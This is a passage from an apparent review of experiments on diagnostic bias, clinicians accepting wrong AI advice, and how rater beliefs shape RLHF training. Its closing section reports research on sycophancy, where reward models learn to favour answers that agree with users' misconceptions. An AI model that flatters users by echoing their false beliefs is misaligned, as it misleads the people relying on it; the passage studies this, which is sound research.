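Later attempts to plant a diagnosis in this way have had mixed results. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, had 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study, their accuracy was 0.56 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases resembling the other. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, found that accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.24 among Brazilian residents who had not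 recently practised on the relevant group of diseases. But Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, tried the Rotterdam method on 117 residents, more than in any of the other studies, and found no significant effect.

### A diagnosis suggested by someone else

Reviewing an AI output is more like judging a colleague's suggestion than remembering a recent patient. In *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (2012), Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues gave 24 residents six cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and half the suggestions were wrong. On average, the residents accepted 2.21 of the three correct suggestions and rejected 1.42 of the three wrong ones, so they accepted about 53% of the wrong suggestions.

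The same group then tested whether a run of good suggestions would make residents less careful. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), 38 residents had 75 seconds to judge each of eight cases. One of the wrong suggestions was a flare-up of ulcerative colitis in a patient who had a bowel infection. Half saw four correct suggestions first, and the other half saw four wrong ones first. The order made no significant difference. Residents accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions. They accepted 52% of the wrong ones according to the article's discussion, but about 41% when calculated from its mean scores.

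In a pilot test, 15 other residents diagnosed the same cases without suggestions and in the same amount of time. They were right 82% of the time on the cases that later carried wrong suggestions, so at most 18% of their answers could have matched those suggestions. Residents in the main experiment accepted at least 41% of the wrong suggestions, so the suggestions probably caused errors. The comparison is rough, though, because a doctor might agree with a plausible diagnosis that they would never have proposed.

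The main result measures how readily residents agree with suggestions. When half the suggestions are correct, anyone who agrees more than half the time will score higher on the correct ones. Going by the mean scores, these residents agreed about 60% of the time. Agreeing this readily would be sensible in a hospital, where most suggestions are right.

The residents reported more experience with the wrongly suggested diseases than with the correctly suggested ones, about 3.9 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale. Van den Berge and colleagues argue that this experience should have made the wrong suggestions easier to reject. It could equally have made them easier to believe, in which case the errors matched the residents' priors. Nobody asked the residents what they suspected before showing them the suggestion, so the data don't show which reading is right.

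Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, had Dutch medical interns each diagnose six referral letters. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one, and two suggested none, which provided a comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. Among the 39 interns analysed, accuracy was 0.51 with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 with none, so the wrong suggestions did not measurably reduce accuracy. Of the 11 interns whose letter about a breathless patient wrongly suggested pneumonia, 10 still correctly diagnosed heart failure.

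The suggestions did narrow the interns' thinking. When asked afterwards what else might be wrong with the patient, they listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses for letters with no suggestion, 1.52 for letters with a correct one and 1.42 for letters with a wrong one. Staal and colleagues think the interns may have avoided errors because beginners reason more deliberately. That explanation would also fit the results for the first-year residents in Rotterdam.

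### How psychiatrists look for evidence

The experiments above recorded only what doctors decided, but Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, also recorded what evidence doctors asked for. They gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a vignette about a 65-year-old man who had taken an overdose of sleeping pills and felt sad and tearful. He had Alzheimer's disease, but the researchers had chosen the opening details to suggest depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists picked depression as their first diagnosis.

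The participants then saw 12 one-line summaries of further information, six pointing to each diagnosis, and could ask for the details behind as many as they liked. The details, unlike the summaries, strongly favoured Alzheimer's. Mendel and colleagues called a search confirmatory if it included more items for the first diagnosis than against it.

| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Wrong at the end | Students | Wrong at the end |
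|---|---|---|---|---|
| More items for the first diagnosis | 10 | 7 (70%) | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Equal numbers | 32 | 15 (47%) | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| More items against it | 33 | 9 (27%) | 23 | 6 (26%) |

The psychiatrists who looked mostly for evidence confirming their first diagnosis were wrong most often, but there were only ten of them. On average, the psychiatrists asked for more evidence against their first diagnosis (4.6 items) than for it (3.8). Of the 31 who ended up wrong, 24 had searched evenly or mostly for contrary evidence. If the ten confirmatory searchers had made errors only as often as those who searched evenly, there would have been about two fewer errors in total. Even this estimate assumes that the way they searched caused the errors. Participants chose how to search, and those who were already surer of depression, or knew less about dementia, may have searched differently for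 that reason.

The ready-made list may also have made psychiatrists look more open-minded than they usually are, because it put contrary evidence in front of them. In *On the use of positive test strategies*, 83 psychologists and psychiatrists had to write their own questions to test a first impression. They wrote far more confirming questions than disconfirming ones, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. A reviewer who must think up the contrary question, such as whether the patient has had an operation lately, is in the same position as these 83 participants.

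There is no simple rule about how experience affects a doctor's risk of error. Less experienced psychiatrists searched for confirmation more often, but in Rotterdam it was the more senior residents whom the recent case misled. Seniority probably brings both quicker recognition and more knowledge of what else to look for.

### Simulated emergencies

Vignettes leave out the pressure of a real ward. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, reviewed 70 training sessions in which 25 newly qualified Australian doctors treated a computerised mannequin while actors played the other staff. In one scenario, heart trouble left a patient breathless after knee surgery. In another, a prescription error caused a painkiller overdose that left a patient barely conscious.

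Two specialists watched the recordings and marked the biases they saw. They found anchoring in 76% of the 70 sessions and premature closure in 79%. The doctors still reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, or 85% of those with a recorded result, so at least 40 sessions had both anchoring and a correct diagnosis. Diagnoses tended to come later in sessions with anchoring, which matters in an emergency.

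These high rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers planted no misleading expectation, so they could not compare doctors who had been given one with doctors who had not. The specialists also knew the right answer to each scenario and had discussed beforehand how each bias might appear in it. A doctor who settles early on the correct diagnosis may get the same mark for anchoring as a doctor who settles early on a wrong diagnosis.

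### Anchoring or selective search?

Martínez and Martínez extend their criticism to much of the vignette research, and most of the experiments above also cannot separate anchoring from confirmation bias. The residents who accepted a wrong suggestion could see the whole case, but nobody recorded which findings they attended to. A recent case could likewise give a resident an initial diagnosis that is hard to abandon, or a hypothesis that affects how they read the new case.

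Mendel and colleagues did record the psychiatrists' search for information, which makes their design the most informative of these experiments. It still doesn't show why 24 psychiatrists looked at contrary evidence and kept the wrong diagnosis. They may have given the opening description too much weight. They may have explained away what they read, which would be confirmation bias in interpretation rather than in search. Or they may not have known enough about dementia to see why the evidence mattered.

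Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment in which doctors would see a cue that either suggests a disease or is irrelevant, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and would write down their own hypotheses either before or after seeing it. The researchers would also track which tests each doctor ordered, since a doctor who orders only tests that could support the suggestion is searching selectively. The irrelevant cue may be hard to use because, although a stray number can shift an estimate of probability, it isn't clear which diagnosis "47th" would favour.

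If the problem is anchoring, a hospital can hide the first cue until the doctor has formed an opinion. Martínez and Martínez suggest milder measures, such as record screens that make earlier impressions less prominent, or asking doctors for several hypotheses at the start. If the problem is selective search, hiding the cue does nothing because the doctor already has a hypothesis. The doctor has to look for evidence against that hypothesis, which takes more effort. Martínez and Martínez warn that this may waste scarce time when the problem is simple anchoring.

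Hiding the cue also works only if the cue created the expectation. The doctor in the invented case expected heart failure because the patient had a long history of it. Holding back the AI summary would have shown what the doctor expected beforehand, but would not have changed that expectation.

### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about whether biases explain most diagnostic errors. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, and Mark Graber are prominent among those who argue that doctors usually have the knowledge they need but misapply it, often because a mental shortcut misleads them. Their best-known evidence is a review by Graber's team of 100 real errors. The team attributed only about 3% of the errors to missing knowledge, according to the summary in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues,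 2020). In one case, doctors diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a raised white cell count, although the count was stable and the patient had a bone marrow disorder.

Prakash and colleagues offer some support for this view. When a senior doctor questioned the participants at the end of each session, all of them knew how the condition they had just faced usually presents, though many did not fully know how to treat it.

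The other side, which includes the medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman, replies that a bias is easy to see once you know the diagnosis was wrong. Norman helped test this directly in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017). The researchers asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and mark which biases they saw in the doctor's reasoning. The physicians should have been good at this, since they were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. The cases were ambiguous, and the researchers gave half of them an outcome that implied the diagnosis was correct and the other half an outcome that implied it was wrong.

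The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. This is *hindsight bias*, in which knowing an outcome changes how people judge the decision that came before it. The physicians also barely agreed on which biases were present, scoring between 0.000 and 0.044 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every physician saw an outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how many biases they would have reported without one.

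This is a serious problem for reviews of known errors, including Graber's, because the people labelling the errors know that something went wrong. It is much less of a problem for experiments that plant an expectation and then count wrong answers, because nobody has to judge whether the reasoning looked biased. Investigations of AI errors will need the same caution. If a doctor approves a false AI summary that later harms a patient, investigators may judge the doctor's trust in the machine careless, even though they would have considered it reasonable if the summary had been right.

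Norman's side also points to timing. If errors come from hasty shortcuts, slower diagnoses should be more accurate. Staal and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Jonathan Sherbino, Norman and others in which faster diagnoses were correct as often as slower ones, or more often. Fast doctors might be better doctors, so Staal and colleagues compared each resident's times on correct and incorrect diagnoses. Residents took 115 seconds on average when right and 129 when wrong.

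But easy cases take less time and are more often diagnosed correctly, as Staal and colleagues acknowledge, so this does not show that haste is harmless. The same experiment included an exploratory analysis of the few cases where the planted diagnosis seemed to have some influence. Residents who gave that diagnosis took 115 seconds, the same as for correct answers, while other wrong answers took 136. The difference was not statistically significant and involved only 28 residents. If it held up, it would mean that doctors reach an error that fits their expectations as quickly as they reach the correct answer, so hesitation would be a poor warning sign of such errors.

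The best evidence suggests that the two explanations partly overlap. Mamede and colleagues primed 62 residents with a disease so that it was fresh in their minds, then tested how well they knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Residents had two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to a disease. Those in the lower half on this test wrongly diagnosed the primed disease in an average of 0.97 out of four cases, against 0.35 for those in the upper half. In cases without priming, the two halves hardly differed (0.61 and 0.52). Both halves took about the same time, so the more knowledgeable residents did not avoid the error by thinking longer.

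A misleading cue therefore seems to do most harm when the doctor lacks the fact that would expose it. Residents were not randomly assigned to the two halves, however, and the well-informed ones may differ in other ways. The Brazilian experiment avoided this problem by teaching randomly chosen residents the distinguishing features a week in advance, and those residents then resisted the planted diagnosis. Graber's 3% is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who has heard of a bone marrow disorder but doesn't know that it can raise the white cell count will look biased to someone reading the notes afterwards.

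### From planted cases to real ones

A planted expectation can cause errors, at least in some doctors and on some cases. The experiments don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose misleading cases. The 41% of psychiatrists who ended up wrong were judging a single vignette, designed so that nearly everyone would start with the wrong idea. Real first impressions are usually better than that. But Mendel and colleagues point out that real doctors are often short of time, which seems to increase confirmation bias, while Martínez and Martínez note that examining a patient or talking to a colleague can interrupt it. The true rate could be higher or lower than in the experiments, and finding it requires something like the hospital records that a later section examines.

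The experiments also provide little evidence on whether a second person would catch the mistake. Two psychiatrists picked at random from Mendel's sample and working separately would both be wrong about 17% of the time. They would disagree about 48% of the time, which would at least alert someone. In ordinary review, however, the second person sees the first one's conclusion. The residents who judged suggested diagnoses come closest to that situation, and they accepted roughly half of the wrong ones. But they were given no reasoning for the suggestions and had about 75 seconds to decide, whereas an AI summary includes an argument and a reviewer can go back to the record.

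## Experiments on experts checking AI advice

An expert's first judgment can be right or wrong, and so can the AI advice that follows, which gives four combinations. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) names each one, building on earlier work by Jussupow and colleagues. When the two answers differ, the expert learns that at least one is wrong, but a match looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong, so nothing prompts the expert to check again.

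The table below gives results for the four combinations from an experiment on skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians whether images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, first without AI advice and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI system that explained its reasons. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) sorted 1,508 of these diagnoses, from 109 clinicians, in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*.

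| Clinician's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Name | Diagnoses | Clinician switched | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | True confirmation | 853 | 58 (7%) | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | True conflict | 359 | 199 (55%) | 160 |
| Right | Wrong | False conflict | 146 | 64 (44%) | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation | 150 | 19 (13%) | 131 |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so when a clinician and the AI system were both wrong, they had made the same mistake. The bottom row therefore contains prior-matching errors, and the row above it contains prior-contradicting errors. Clinicians ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 131 of 150 cases (87%) when it matched their first diagnosis, and in 64 of 146 cases (44%) when it didn't. By this measure, the false approval rate was about twice as high for prior-matching errors.

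Part of that gap probably comes from lesions that were hard for both the clinicians and the AI to diagnose. The AI was wrong on 29% of the diagnoses that clinicians first got wrong and on 15% of those they first got right.

A clinician could also approve a matching error by ignoring the AI and giving the same answer twice. Someone who always did this would approve every matching error and no contradicting ones. Clinicians usually kept the mistakes that the AI shared, but the counts don't establish that the AI's agreement made anyone less careful. To test that, researchers would need some clinicians to judge the same images a second time without AI, and see whether they corrected more than 13% of such mistakes.

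### Doctors whose mistakes the AI repeated

Rosenbacke studied what doctors do when an AI agrees with them. Eleven physicians made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infection in children, using only data on risk factors. For each child, the physician made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then saw an explanation of it, and could revise the diagnosis after each step. The AI was designed to be wrong 40% of the time. Almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI confirmed, and these cases accounted for about two-thirds of all errors.

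The physicians also described their reasoning aloud. When the AI contradicted them, they worked hard to understand why. When it confirmed a wrong diagnosis, they were reluctant to look for more information and did not try to understand its explanation, whether or not it matched their own reasoning. These accounts are more informative than the error count because they suggest that the physicians focused on surprising advice, as the theory predicts.

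The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the set-up. Rosenbacke counted false confirmation in 26% of all diagnoses. Since the AI was wrong on 40%, the physician had made the same mistake in about 65% of the cases where the AI erred. In the melanoma experiment, the AI was wrong on only 20% of diagnoses, and shared mistakes made up 131 of the 413 final errors, or about a third. The ear infection experiment was also small and had no separate control group. Rosenbacke acknowledges that the physicians' behaviour is consistent with confirmation bias but does not prove it.

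These results bear on whether AI can serve as a second opinion. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over this question. Kempt and Nagel would call in another doctor only when the AI's conclusion differs substantially from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand would ask for another human opinion whether or not the two agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress the danger of false confirmation and advise doctors to decide before they consult the AI. A later section examines this remedy.

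If a flawless second doctor settled all 505 disagreements between clinician and AI in the melanoma data, and nobody reconsidered the 1,003 diagnoses on which they agreed, the error rate would fall from the 34% that clinicians managed alone to about 10%. Every remaining error would match the first clinician's prior. Having the second doctor check the agreed diagnoses too would remove these errors, but it would take about twice as many consultations as settling the disagreements and catch far fewer errors per consultation, because the first clinician was wrong in 15% of the agreements, compared with 71% of the disagreements.

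### Estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied false confirmation by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and an overestimate can lead to a falsely reassuring result.

The experts first judged every image on their own. Two weeks later, they judged the images again with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images. In each round, half the images had a ten-second timer and blurred as time ran out.

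In the first analysis by Rosbach and colleagues, experts who started closer to the AI's wrong estimate also ended closer to it. The analysis used the 216 cases in which the expert's final estimate was more than five percentage points off and the AI's estimate, the expert's earlier unaided estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. For every 10 points of distance between the AI's estimate and the unaided one, the distance between the AI's estimate and the final one grew by about 6.1 points (a coefficient of 0.61).

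This does not show that experts prefer advice that agrees with them. An expert who always moves 39% of the way toward the AI's estimate will start 10 points from it and finish 6.1 points away, or start 30 points from it and finish 18.3 points away. That gives a coefficient of 0.61 without any confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to estimate how much weight the final answer gave to each earlier estimate. They again used only wrong final answers, this time from experts whose unaided estimates had also been wrong.

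| | AI within 15 points of the expert's first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts gave more weight to the AI when it supported their own flawed judgment. The AI's weight is 0.17 higher in the first column, but the standard error of this difference is about 0.18 if we treat the two groups as independent, so the difference could easily be chance. The weights in that column are imprecise because it is hard to tell which of two estimates an expert followed when the two nearly coincide.

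The analysis kept only final answers that were still wrong, so it left out any expert who noticed a shared mistake and corrected it. It therefore cannot be used to calculate a false approval rate.

Experts reported more confidence in a wrong answer when the AI's estimate was close to their own. Feeling surer when a second source agrees is reasonable, but it makes experts' doubts a poor guide to the mistakes they share with the AI.

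Under time pressure, the coefficient from the first analysis fell from 0.65 to 0.56, which Rosbach and colleagues read as weaker confirmation bias. They had predicted stronger bias, since other researchers had found that hurried criminal investigators relied more on what they already believed. The experts' reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias takes over when experts are hurried.

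The apparent fall in confirmation bias may simply reflect the rise in reliance on the AI. The coefficient measures how much of the original gap remains, so it falls whenever people rely on the AI more. A drop from 0.65 to 0.56 is what we would see if experts moved 44% of the way toward the AI's estimate instead of 35%.

### A preference for matching advice

Rosbach and colleagues modelled their first analysis on an experiment by Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan. They report that psychologists in that experiment trusted an AI's recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgments. Psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of advice that differed from their opinion.

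Some extra trust is justified when advice matches the clinician's own opinion, as it is for any expected answer. In the melanoma data, the AI was right 85% of the time when it agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis and 71% of the time when it disagreed. The clinicians' final diagnoses matched the AI's 92% of the time when it had agreed with them and 52% of the time when it had not, so acceptance varied much more than reliability did. Clinicians can see the image, so they need not follow these averages, but they seem to have given their own first opinion too much weight.

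In another experiment that Rosbach and colleagues cite, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of familiar errors. They compared two equally accurate AI systems, one that made human-like errors and one that made errors of a different kind, and people agreed more with the first. If this holds for experts, they could accept an AI system's advice more often than its accuracy justifies when its mistakes resemble their own.

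### Wrong advice in general

Experts also accept wrong advice that contradicts them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, returned to the tumour-cell experiment to study automation bias and anchoring. Wrong AI estimates overturned experts' correct unaided estimates at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review of medical decision aids gave a range of 6 to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or more confident when working alone.

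Across the whole experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but that label is debatable. As they note, it is generally rational to give well-meant, independent advice about half the weight, and people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. The experts also became more accurate overall with the AI.

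Most trials of wrong advice, like the earlier experiments with suggested diagnoses, don't record what each doctor believed beforehand, so they can't separate errors that matched the doctor's beliefs from errors that contradicted them.

The best-known example is a US experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. Clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, their accuracy was 73% without AI, 75.9% with a standard AI model and 61.7% with a systematically biased one. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased in relation to patient demographics.

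This resembles the invented case of the breathless woman, but the totals cannot show how often the biased model confirmed a clinician's own suspicion. Clinicians were wrong 27% of the time at baseline. Some of the model's wrong answers would have matched those mistakes and added little to the fall in accuracy, because the clinician would have been wrong anyway. A trial that measures only lost accuracy can therefore make errors that match clinicians' priors look harmless.

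In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small experiment on chest X-rays, researchers told radiologists that an AI had rated eight negative cases abnormal. The false positive rate was 51.4% without AI and 86.0% with the incorrect AI results. About half the readings would have been wrong without the AI. Even if all of these stayed wrong, the AI results must have turned at least 71% of the other readings from right to wrong. The margins of error are very wide with only eight cases, but deference alone can evidently produce a high false approval rate for errors that contradict the reader's own judgment.

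Wrong advice can also make doctors more confident when it changes their minds. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a pilot experiment in which general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A rise in confidence after AI advice is therefore not unique to false confirmation.

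### Whether explanations help

In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians' accuracy did not improve by a statistically significant amount when the biased model came with image-based explanations, which might let an expert see that the AI's reasoning is poor. Accuracy was 61.7% without the explanations and 63.9% with them, well below the clinicians' unaided 73%.

Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI results and found a larger benefit from heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong result in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they gave their own reading first, they changed it to match the AI's in 33.9% of cases. Heatmaps cut these figures to 17.8% and 17.2%.

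The two experiments used different images, errors and participants, so their results may not really conflict. A heatmap helps most if it points to something that a trained person can see is normal. It would help less if the AI highlighted a plausible area for the wrong reason.

Experts can also use explanations to support what they already think. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision but did not abandon it when the explanations contradicted it. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians who agreed with the AI trusted it slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was only 0.087, so shared reasoning explained very little of their trust.

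HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin conditions by Xu and colleagues. Lay people became more accurate with every kind of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were especially effective at raising their confidence. Most of the other systems in this section gave a label, a number or a highlighted image, so experiments with them may understate how convincing a fluent written argument can be.

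### Warnings and distrust

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested the simpler remedy of telling people that the AI can be wrong. Their participants, who were students and online recruits, not experts, sorted invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI always gave the wrong answer for one type of sample.

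In the first experiment, participants who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong got 13% of these samples wrong. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy got 29% wrong, and those who had read the equivalent statement that 80% of its recommendations were correct got 20% wrong. Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the trials with AI.

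A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in the second experiment, where error rates were about 17% with the warning and 30% without it. In the third experiment, the rates did not differ significantly, at 32% with the warning and 35% without it. People working without AI in that experiment got only 4% wrong.

That 4% also shows that people could nearly always see the right answer for themselves, so the AI's mistakes contradicted what they would otherwise have concluded. A warning to trust their own judgment can help then, but it is less likely to help someone whose judgment is wrong in the same way as the AI's.

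The third experiment also suggests that AI advice can create the beliefs that its later errors match. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning got 24% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 15% for people who had used it with a warning and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced these later errors, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the evidence that the warning helped is weak.

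Making experts more distrustful in general would also lead them to abandon correct diagnoses. Rosenbacke compared melanoma diagnoses in which clinicians reported high and low trust in the AI's advice. Clinicians revised only 2.3% of the mistakes they shared with the AI when trust was high, compared with 50% when it was low. But in the low-trust cases they also abandoned 40.5% of the correct diagnoses on which they and the AI had agreed. Correct agreements were nearly six times as common as shared mistakes, so if clinicians had revised all agreed diagnoses at the low-trust rates, they would have fixed 75 errors and made about 345 new ones.

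Those rates come from harder cases than average, and the trust ratings may partly reflect clinicians' decisions, since a clinician who rejects advice is unlikely to report trusting it. Even so, doubting all advice is a poor way for experts to find the mistakes they share with the AI. They need some way to tell when to doubt advice they agree with.

### When AI advice improves results

AI advice often helps experts despite these errors. In the melanoma experiment, the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 509 to 413 with the AI. The AI alone made 296 errors, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always following it. Rejecting good advice caused more errors than rejecting bad advice prevented. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reaches the same conclusion from an experiment with radiologists and novices.

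With AI advice, the 20 weakest clinicians went from 145 wrong diagnoses to 99, while the 15 strongest went from 26 to 38. Some of this may be chance, because Wies and colleagues grouped the clinicians by their scores without AI, and people with unusually good or bad scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. But the strongest clinicians also started with the most correct answers, so they had more that could change to wrong ones.

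AI advice has improved performance on other medical tasks too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) found that both lung specialists and other physicians made better predictions about lung cancer patients when they used an AI tool that explained its output.

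The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish randomised trial of mammography screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening without raising more false alarms, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. The share of cancers missed at screening was therefore about a quarter lower with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference was not statistically significant.

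This result counts against any general claim that AI advice reinforces experts' expectations. Few women who attend screening have breast cancer, so radiologists expect a normal reading, and a missed cancer is the error that fits their prior. AI support made that error less common. It can do this only where the AI detects cancers that radiologists would overlook, so a system that had learned to miss the same cancers as radiologists would prevent fewer of these errors.

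## Experiments on human ratings and the models trained on them

Raters' shared beliefs can make a model's errors more common only if the beliefs change the ratings and the ratings change the trained model's behavior. Researchers have tested both steps, but mostly in separate experiments with different raters, tasks and models.

### From beliefs to ratings

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changed what people believed about an AI system before asking for their preferences. People recruited online compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, knowing that their choices were meant to improve it. The car drove legally in every video, but in one video of each pair it drove faster, in a way that could cause a crash if it made a mistake. Beforehand, one randomly chosen group watched the car drive well, another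 watched it drift across lanes and hit obstacles, and a third saw neither.

People who had watched the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than did people who had watched the good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes would have the stronger preference for cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

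The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. That filter could distort the comparison, because the videos may also have affected people's confidence. The crashes may have made people think more about safety, as well as lowering their opinion of the car.

These raters were not necessarily biased. A risky manoeuvre is a good choice for a driver who can carry it out, so a rater who overestimates the car will sincerely prefer the wrong video. Dandekar and colleagues simulated how such mistakes affect behaviour. An agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and artificial raters assumed that it moved at random some of the time. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 on average when its raters assumed this, and 3.47 when they assumed half its moves were random. The correct assumption gave the best score in three of the four settings tested.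 The simulation covers both the ratings and the resulting behaviour, but the ratings came from a formula rather than from people.

A rater can also form a belief about an answer while reading it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also marked a sample themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores that other crowdworkers gave. The models are long out of date, and the researchers concede that their own marking was not strictly unbiased.

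Hosking and colleagues also included answers that models had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, raters would judge the rest of an answer more leniently when it makes a good first impression by fitting their priors, though the experiment didn't test this.

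Some ratings may not reflect any firm belief. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected response as their choice. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had chosen a response that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

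Most people would have had no strong opinion about this unfamiliar text. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people missed 87% of swaps between faces they had chosen, but only half to two-thirds of swaps in their own moral attitudes. The experiments differ in many ways, but the gap in miss rates suggests that people notice more when they have a prior to compare with. Since arbitrary choices mostly cancel out, a few raters with a firm view could decide which answer earns more reward.

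### From ratings to reward models

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that ratings favour agreement. They had GPT-4 label how the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

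Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 3.4-point preference for agreement in this dataset when users made invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and a 14.5-point preference when they made valid factual claims. Much of what raters reward may therefore be agreement with users who are correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still wrongly learn to associate reward with agreement in general.

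Sharma and colleagues also ran a test closer to errors that match overseers' priors. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and paired a response that explained the truth with one that convincingly agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably for misconceptions that the model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

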